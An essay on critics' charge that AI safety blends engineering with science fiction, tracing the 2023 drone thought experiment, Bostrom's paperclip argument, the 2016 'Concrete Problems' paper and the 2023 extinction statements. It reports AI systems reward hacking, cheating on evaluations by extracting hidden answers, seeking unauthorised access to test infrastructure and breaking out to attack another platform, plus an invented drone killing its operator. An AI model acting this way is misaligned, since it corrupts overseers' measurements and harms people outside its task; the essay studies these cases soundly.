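# The charge that AI safety mixes engineering with science fiction, and its effect on the field's credibility

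## What critics mean by science fiction, and a drone test that never happened

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse or systems that escape human control. It ranges from faults that engineers can reproduce on demand to existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Most arguments about existential risk from AI concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Critics complain that people in the field present the reproducible faults and the speculative futures together, in language and images from science fiction, so the public cannot tell how much evidence supports either. They say this damages the field's credibility and draws attention from present harms, the damage AI already does through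 discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users.

Some critics regard the catastrophic risks as imaginary, while others think they are serious enough to deserve better evidence. A May 2023 talk about a military drone contains most of what these critics object to. Journalists and fact-checkers scrutinized the talk within days, so it is fairly easy to see how much of it was engineering and how much was invention.

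### The talk and its correction

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of roughly seventy speakers. He had helped develop a system that takes over the controls of an F-16 fighter to stop it hitting the ground, and he was working on F-16s that fly themselves.

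Robinson and Bridgewater reported for the society, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, that Hamilton described a drone being trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The operator sometimes said no, and the drone then "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective", Hamilton told the audience. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

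Robinson and Bridgewater put this under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and said that the example seemed to come from a science fiction thriller. Their next paragraph describes a talk by another American officer, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, who presented his series of short stories as fiction meant to make commanders think about future weapons.

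The story reached a mass audience on the evening of Thursday 1 June, when Vice reported that a drone had "gone rogue" in an Air Force test. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines, and Channel 4 found that the Vice article had collected tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the society's account on his blog the same day and later added a note that it was a thought experiment (Willison, 2023). At 8:37 on Thursday evening, Vice corrected its article by putting quotation marks around "kills" and stressing that no actual human had died. It added a denial from the Air Force at 12:55 in the morning and a retraction from Hamilton at 7:30.

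Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run any such simulation and said the colonel's remarks appeared to have been taken out of context. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke", and that the drone test was a thought experiment from outside the military. His explanation is better than hers, since "We were training it in simulation" would mean the same in any context. According to Air Force Times, he still said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome".

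There is no reason to believe the test happened, since the only witness withdrew his account and nobody produced a record of it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* did raise the possibility that headquarters press officers were unaware of an obscure simulation at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not verify every simulation the military had run or establish where the thought experiment came from. The correction spread more slowly than the story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the retraction, whose narrator said the drone "had a mind of its own".

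### The fault inside the story

Hamilton's example involves reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher score. The designer sets the scoring rule. A misspecified objective is a goal or reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted, so pursuing it well gives bad results.

Suppose, for illustration, that a mission has ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores seven, while one that first kills the operator and then strikes every site scores ten. If the designer deducts twenty points for killing the operator, that plan scores minus ten and obeying scores higher again. But a drone that destroys the tower and then strikes every site still scores ten, because the designer set no penalty for destroying the tower. More generally,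 if the operator vetoes *v* strikes and a given way of silencing the operator carries a penalty of *p* points, the drone scores higher by silencing the operator whenever *p* is smaller than *v*. The designer has to think of every such way in advance. Awarding points only for authorised strikes would remove this incentive, but the drone would then gain from anything that made the operator approve more strikes.

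A program could behave this way without resenting its operator or even understanding what an operator is. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, said in interviews for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* that programs trained this way often do surprising things, but rarely because they grasp the situation and turn on their controllers. Instead, he said, they take directions literally or find loopholes in the reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last block landed so that it would never lose. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. It is one form of misalignment, in which a system pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend.

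The drone story requires more than a badly designed score, though. The simulator must also represent the operator as something the drone can destroy, let the drone fire without permission, and keep awarding points once the operator is gone. Before the retraction, The War Zone's journalists wondered how the drone could have attacked the operator if every strike needed human approval. They also wondered why the designers would penalize the drone for hitting friendly forces when they could have made such strikes impossible. Anyone who had run the simulation would have had to settle these details, which a thought experiment can leave vague.

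This may explain why two people with relevant experience disagreed. Hamilton thought the outcome plausible, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened as described and that the military's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Both could be right if Hamilton was thinking of a carelessly built simulation and Shanahan was thinking of a weapon being prepared for service.

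### Four kinds of claim

Much of the confusion in this case, and in the wider dispute, comes from running together four kinds of claim that need different evidence:

- An observed event is something an AI system did in the world outside a test, with records to show it.
- A test result is something a system did in a situation that researchers built for it.
- An extrapolation is a claim about future systems that someone reaches by argument or by extending a trend.
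- An illustration is an invented story that someone uses to explain or dramatise a claim.

Scharre's Tetris program is a test result. Hamilton's belief that an armed drone might one day attack its operator is an extrapolation from such results, and his story of a drone that killed its operator is an illustration. He told the story as if it were a test result, the press repeated it as one, and Vice had to remind readers that it was not an observed event. The headlines were about the invented killing rather than the real fault in the scoring. Hamilton could have used the Tetris story to make much the same point about machines that follow instructions literally, and he would have had nothing to retract.

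Vice's article also grouped the drone with two cases from outside any laboratory: a lawyer who had filed a court document full of precedents that ChatGPT made up, and a man who took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. It called these "instances of AI going rogue". Both events happened, and the second is as grave as a present harm can be, but neither involved a machine turning on its controllers to reach a goal. By giving them the same label as the drone, Vice made the drone story seem more real and made it harder to see what had gone wrong in each case.

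### What "science fiction" means as a complaint

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, gives a full statement of the critics' case in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025). He compares attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to attending a service in someone else's church. He describes the people there as well-meaning experts, but their reasoning troubles him. He says presenters report that AI has disrupted markets less than expected, then take questions as though economic upheaval were under way. Sceptics, he says, apologise for being sceptics before they speak. He runs together several objections that should be separated because each calls for a different answer.

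One complaint is that AI safety borrows its plots and images from fiction. Salvaggio thinks that advocates of existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists because their warnings fit beliefs formed by "decades of science fiction, from R.U.R. to Her". R.U.R. is the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", and Her is a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) develop this idea in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, such as a climate report, from extrinsic causes, such as a disaster film, which change how much people worry without adding evidence. They allow that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, and suspect that Skynet accounts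 for part of the remaining worry. The distinction is useful, but because they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, they can show only that films distort the level of worry, not that it is too high.

A second objection is that the claims cannot yet be tested. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, and "pure speculation is bound only by the limits of the imagination", as Salvaggio puts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the study of existential risk, conceded in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the topic is necessarily highly speculative. He argued in the same passage that trial and error is futile here, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger might mean waiting for the catastrophe itself. That is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't establish which of many untested dangers to act on, and Salvaggio asks for rigour in making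 that choice.

The remaining objection is to anthropomorphism, which means describing a system in terms of human motives beyond what the evidence shows. Hamilton, for example, said the drone "started realising" things. In a better-known case, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model posing as a blind person and trying to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that retellings usually omit the researchers' role. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. The paper compares such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which impressed almost everyone until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers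 were unconsciously prompting the signs.

Salvaggio also worries that such language may make people trust AI too much. People trust a system less when an engineer describes its failure as a fault in a calculation, but if a commentator calls the same failure the rise of deceptive machines, they may think the system is clever and rely on it where they should not. He considers misplaced trust in brittle systems the greatest risk AI poses.

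Some of his essay has aged poorly. He attributed many of AI's apparent improvements to tricks of presentation that lead users to trust it. Less than a year later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company's platform, which such tricks do not explain. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, cites the incident against critics on the left who dismiss the danger. The essay's objection to loose vocabulary still holds, because people have more reason to describe exactly what a system did when the system is more capable.

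The three objections don't always apply together, as the drone story shows. Journalists supplied most of the *Terminator* imagery, and Hamilton described the drone as "realising" things, but the scenario was testable with only a simulator and a scoring rule.

### The alleged costs

Critics also mean different things when they say this does damage. People inside the field most readily mention lost credibility. Summerfield and colleagues warn that if some safety researchers do work that is not credible, the whole field suffers. Shanahan said of the drone story that "the damage was done" before the retractions came, but he was thinking of the Pentagon's reputation. People who already distrusted the military's use of AI saw their worst fears confirmed, and when they learned that the test was imaginary, they answered that it could have happened. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director,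 disagreed, saying that the thought experiment should increase confidence because it showed officials looking for hazards in advance. Neither man offered a measurement. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story would have interested only a few specialists in military AI, but it appeared just as technology executives and engineers were publicly warning of extinction.

A separate charge is that AI safety neglects present harms, which the science writer Ball (2026) makes in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The distraction hypothesis is the causal claim that talk of existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Agar and Vilaça propose a mechanism based on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear leaves less worry for the old ones. They worry mainly that fear of Skynet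 crowds out concern about climate change. They acknowledge that the argument holds only if the pool cannot grow. Studying what people read, fund and legislate about could show whether it can.

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that when a company warns that its product might end the world, the warning works as free advertising, because the company is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Some on the left use the term “criti-hype” for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology while warning of its power.

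The claim that science fiction damages the field's credibility is hard to reconcile with the claim that it provides free advertising, because a warning helps sell a product only to people who believe it. Salvaggio himself says that advocates of existential risk have been *more* persuasive to lawmakers than sceptics have. If he is right, imagery borrowed from science fiction gained them credibility with lawmakers. It may still have lost them some among scientists, or among readers who remember the last retraction. Critics who say that science fiction harms the field's standing therefore need to specify which audience they mean.

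### Who the critics are

People with very different aims use the same phrase. Scholars of AI ethics want regulators to start from documented harms and the companies responsible for them. Salvaggio wants conferences to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose design outpaced its safety and whose failings changed how the industry built cars. The linguist Emily Bender objects to journalists treating people who build AI as the authorities on where it is going. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, cites her to argue that the industry imposed the story of extinction, drawing on a long history of tales about intelligent machines.

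Sceptical AI researchers make a narrower complaint, usually about what the technology can do and how soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) says AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. He wants journalists to separate what a witness knows from what the witness is guessing.

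Some opponents of regulation object to frightening stories about AI because they lead to rules. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives* (Çelebi, 2026) reported in January on an interview with Huang, who runs the chipmaker. He complained that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with an end-of-the-world, "science fiction narrative", and asked why they were talking to governments about regulations that would "suffocate startups". He also argued that gloom scares off investment that would make AI safer. Huang sells the hardware that AI runs on, so he has an obvious interest in the debate, but his position was less simple than the headlines suggested. PC Gamer reported that he granted that the pessimists say many sensible things, and TechSpot quoted him as calling it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side.

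Summerfield and colleagues wrote as AI safety researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs as well as its most striking instance, to include control conditions, to say in advance what would count as evidence, and to be sparing with words such as "pretend" and "want". They say they ask for this because they take existential risk seriously. Quoting them beside Huang as if both called the danger a fantasy would misrepresent them. Huang's and Salvaggio's concerns also differ, since Huang fears that the stories will lead to regulation and Salvaggio fears that they will lead to regulation aimed at the wrong thing.

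### Does it matter that a scenario resembles a film?

Defenders have long had a general reply. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that such stories are no basis for conclusions about the real world, because writers invent and select them for the purposes of fiction.

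It is a mistake to fear AI because of *Terminator*, or to dismiss a danger because it sounds like *Terminator*. A film about an event is evidence for the event only if such films are more likely to be made if the event is coming than if it is not. Screenwriters choose what will hold an audience, so the two likelihoods should be about equal, and the film should leave the probability of the event unchanged.

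That seems right about the event, but it gives too little weight to how people judge it. In 2002, Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate dramatic scenarios and underrate dull ones. His example of an overrated scenario was human heroes beating off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. He contrasted it with humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, which may be much more probable but would make a poor film. Someone who notices that a fear resembles a familiar plot therefore has some reason to check where their confidence came from, and to discard whatever part came from films. This is close to what Agar and Vilaça ask for, but Bostrom thought the correction might raise the total probability assigned to existential disaster, because it restores weight to undramatic scenarios.

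The reply also deals only with borrowed plots, and doesn't defend claims that lack a test or descriptions that credit a program with motives nobody has shown it to have. Hamilton's claim could have been tested in a simulation with a scoring rule, an operator who sometimes says no and a tower that the drone can hit. This is a modest project in reinforcement learning, and it would have shown under what conditions, if any, the drone attacks. Hamilton thought the Air Force had no need to run the simulation.

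## The paperclip thought experiment and its restatement as engineering in 2016

The best-known invented story in AI safety is about a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Like Hamilton's drone, the machine pursues a badly chosen goal at people's expense, but Bostrom never presented the story as a test. It takes up a few lines of a paper he called a "cartoonish sketch".

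### The argument behind the paperclips

The paperclips illustrate an argument by extrapolation that Bostrom developed in the 2003 paper, a 2012 article and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument is about agents, meaning systems that have goals in the outside world and take whatever actions they calculate will best achieve them.

The argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. A machine could be superb at planning and still have no goal except making paperclips. Its programmers might give it such a goal by mistake, and they could not be sure they had avoided the mistake until the machine was running.

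An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then make none. It also has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to minimise paperclips, and to acquire metal, energy and computing power, which would let it make more. Much the same reasoning applies to an agent whose goal is to cure cancer or win at chess. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Some aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If such an agent is also powerful enough to override human resistance, people lose control of their future, even though the agent bears them no ill will.

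Bostrom argued in the 2014 book that limiting the number of paperclips might not solve the problem, because an agent whose goal is to make a million could never be perfectly certain that it had succeeded, and so might go on using resources to check. A kinder goal might not help either. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that maximises smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, by reshaping every human face.

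Bostrom meant the example to show that artificial minds need not have human motives, and he warned in the same paper that anthropomorphism breeds misconceptions about superintelligence. Anthropomorphism is hard to avoid, however, and he himself wrote that the machine would resist any change to its goal "with all its might". He used goal preservation partly to reassure readers, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would have reason to stay friendly. He concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would minimize the overall risk to humanity.

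### Overpopulation on Mars

By early 2015 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Asked about this risk, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars and face serious overcrowding there in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

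Ng did not rule out the danger. Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to other people starting committees to study it, though he didn't want to sit on one. He thought the effect on jobs was the bigger worry. He also argued that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That timescale looks much too long in 2026, when models complete software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day.

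Ng was also answering a somewhat different claim from Bostrom's. He spoke of software that turns evil and said that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience, but a paperclip maximiser need not be evil or conscious. His remark about productivity was harder to answer, because even someone who accepted all of Bostrom's argument would have struggled in 2015 to name an experiment to run on a machine nobody knew how to build.

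### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Sixteen months later, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed several such experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public discussion. It said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. It defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a particular task in mind and the system produces harmful and unexpected results.

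"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also uses an invented running example, a robot that cleans an office. It uses the robot to introduce five problems, each with an experiment that a laboratory could have started immediately.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot goes wrong | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Have an agent move a block past vases in random positions, and see whether it learns to avoid them without instructions |
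| Reward hacking | It earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision | Let an agent distort its own perceptions, and see whether it still pursues the real objective |
| Scalable oversight | It treats a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because people cannot check every decision | Show an agent its reward on only 10% of attempts, and see whether it learns nearly as quickly |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build toy worlds with varied catastrophes that a clever agent could foresee |
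| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and see whether it can tell when noise or accents make it unreliable |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer could recognise good work but cannot inspect enough of it. In the remaining cases the objective may be correct, and the harm comes from how the system learns or from conditions that its training did not cover.

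The paper explains well why obvious fixes fail. As in the drone story, a designer who penalises one kind of damage at a time will miss others. A general penalty for any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that other people make. A penalty for having too much influence over its surroundings might lead the robot to destroy the vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

### A boat race and a bottle of bleach

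In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a real case of reward hacking. The company had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

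DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the points awarded for hitting targets, which were meant to guide the agent towards the finish. Such intermediate rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Roughly, the agent must lose by moving away from the goal whatever it gains by moving towards it, so that a complete circle earns nothing. Ng, who made the Mars remark, had proved this result in 1999 with Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

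A small calculation shows how a measure can be useful at first and harmful later. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who rewards the cleaning robot for using bleach because its success is normally proportional to how much bleach it uses. Suppose the robot uses *x* litres in an evening and earns one point per litre, while the true value to the office is 6*x* − *x*², where 6*x* is the dirt it removes and *x*² is the fumes, damage and waste.

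| Litres of bleach | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −16 |

A designer who had only watched robots use up to three litres of bleach would have seen the reward and the true value always rise together. Under the same rule, a robot that can get two litres does good work, while a more capable one that finds the storeroom and uses eight leaves the office worse off than if it had done nothing. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward while the true reward falls. By that test, the hacking starts after the third litre. The designer could stop rewarding bleach use at that point, but only if they knew where the true value peaks.

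Language models show something similar in training. When the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) began to cheat, the true reward levelled off for two of them and fell for two others. So the curve in the table is one possible outcome, and a milder one is that the system stops improving at what its designers care about.

### Reward hacking in 2026

The same problem has appeared in a more capable system than the boat, which was a simple program in a simple game. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It considers a model to be cheating if it tries to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed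 the expected answer.

METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Dropping those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measure of what Sol can do. The lowest figure might be too low, since a model that cheats on a task could perhaps have solved it honestly. The result shows that reward hacking can now make a measurement that people use to judge how dangerous a model is unreliable.

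The evidence does not show that reward hacking simply grows with capability. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates ranging from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that 13.9% with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning, but warns against generalising from one family of models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also found no clear trend with capability. Every model tried to cheat some of the time on cybersecurity tasks, and the institute concluded that training methods matter a great deal.

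### What this does for the paperclip argument

These results strongly support one premise of Bostrom's argument. Designers often reward a proxy because they cannot write down what they want, and systems that optimise well find ways to score highly on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. The boat's behaviour also modestly fits the orthogonality thesis, since its skill at hitting targets did not lead it to finish the race.

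The boat example does not support the claim about resources and shutdown, because the game had no off switch and the boat gained no power by circling the lagoon. Some newer cases come closer. AISI once set a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently also trying to cheat on a test. In both cases a system sought access it was not supposed to have as a means to a score. This is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense, but it is far from showing a general tendency to seek power whatever the goal.

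Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He explains why it is hard to get from the first to the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The paperclip maximiser has no competing values, since Bostrom gave it only one goal. An argument about real systems has to show that they will be similarly single-minded, or at least that they will care far too little about what happens to people.

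Thorstad accepts that designers will misspecify rewards to some degree, but he doubts that toy examples scale up to catastrophe. He thinks language models are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally because they understand a good deal of ordinary morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and the reasons it gave were sensible.

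That is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right behaviour and then do something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR table in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. But cheating on a programming task is far less harmful than giving everyone cancer, so these results don't answer Thorstad's objection about scale.

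Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, above all a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version of the theorem, an agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If we know nothing about its goals, there is a one in ten chance that it ranks shutdown highest, so nine agents in ten would avoid it. But if we added ninety states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep, the same reasoning would imply that ninety agents in a hundred would count sheep, and the danger would have an absurdly easy solution. Thorstad argues that if this seems wrong, then counting possible goals is not a good guide to what a trained agent will do, because training does not pick goals at random.

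Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defence in response to earlier criticism by Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He also models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, and shows that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses. But he proves that these senses often fail to rank an agent's options, because one option may give more control over some outcomes and another more control over others. We then cannot predict which option the agent will take without knowing its goals. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is.

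Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, but his version of it requires less than Thorstad demands. It is enough that developers cannot be extremely confident, before they deploy a very capable agent, that they have removed a dangerous tendency. The evidence on cheating is relevant because developers have been trying to remove a much smaller tendency and have not reliably succeeded. That evidence gives some reason to doubt assurances of safety, but very little reason to think that catastrophe is likely.

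### What the restatement changed

The 2016 paper still included the larger worry. Amodei and colleagues discuss agents that might stop people shutting them down, and they warn that an agent whose reward depends on a human may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, which is close to the plot of the drone story. They describe work on their practical problems as useful for both short-term and long-term risks. Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. A suspicious reader could call the paper a more respectable form of Bostrom's argument, and would be partly right about the motives behind it.

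The problems do not depend on those motives. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still has reason to want reliable test scores and a boat that finishes the race. In that respect the restatement separated engineering from speculation, and it answered Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to do.

Critics who start from documented harms still found the 2016 paper too theoretical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of its five problems with real accidents. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The car's software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could review how operators behaved and rarely did. The paperclip story and the cleaning robot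 example both focus on what the designers told the machine to do and largely leave out how managers supervise staff.

The paper also did little to strengthen or weaken the catastrophic part of Bostrom's argument. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents that could readily gain overwhelming power, and laboratories can hardly build such an agent to test the prediction. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge", and none of the experiments they proposed would measure whether an agent gathers resources or resists shutdown.

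## The 2023 extinction statement and the test of whether it distracts

In 2016 Dario Amodei, John Schulman and four colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss AI accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Amodei and Schulman both signed a public statement about human extinction in May 2023, when Amodei ran Anthropic and Schulman worked at OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Critics replied that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Two political scientists in Zurich have tested part of that claim.

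### An open letter and a single sentence

The statement was the second public appeal of that spring. The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March and became public about a week later. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000.

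The letter contained four questions, about machines flooding the news with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. People could already document the harm from propaganda, while the nonhuman minds were an extrapolation about systems nobody had built. The footnotes also mixed the two, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others.

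Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not welcome the citation of their paper. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It also said that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which it listed as exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That second criticism goes too far, because the signatories had asked for watermarking and had objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions, although they had written nothing about the workers or the data. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

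The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May and consisted of one sentence. In it, the signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, had not.

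The sentence gives no mechanism by which AI might cause extinction, and no probability, date or remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them. He said a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". Roose observed that researchers sometimes don't explain how AI would cause disruption on such a scale.

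The statement extrapolates without giving an argument. It contains no story and borrows nothing from films, but its only visible support is the list of signatories. Their names carry some weight, since many of them had built the systems in question. But suppose half of them feared engineered pandemics, half feared a runaway superintelligence, and each half found the other's fear far-fetched. All of them could still sign, although no scenario would have the support of more than half.

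The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself. It put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about its size, whereas the signatories had agreed only on its priority. The release also called it crucial to address the negative effects people were already feeling, among which Hendrycks named misuse and misinformation, but the statement did not mention these effects.

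Andrew Ng, who had compared such worries to overpopulation on Mars, was still unconvinced a week after the statement. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but added, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction". He planned to ask people who thought it could, which was reasonable because the statement did not explain how.

### The reply from critics of present harms

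Some of the criticism came before the statement. After Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

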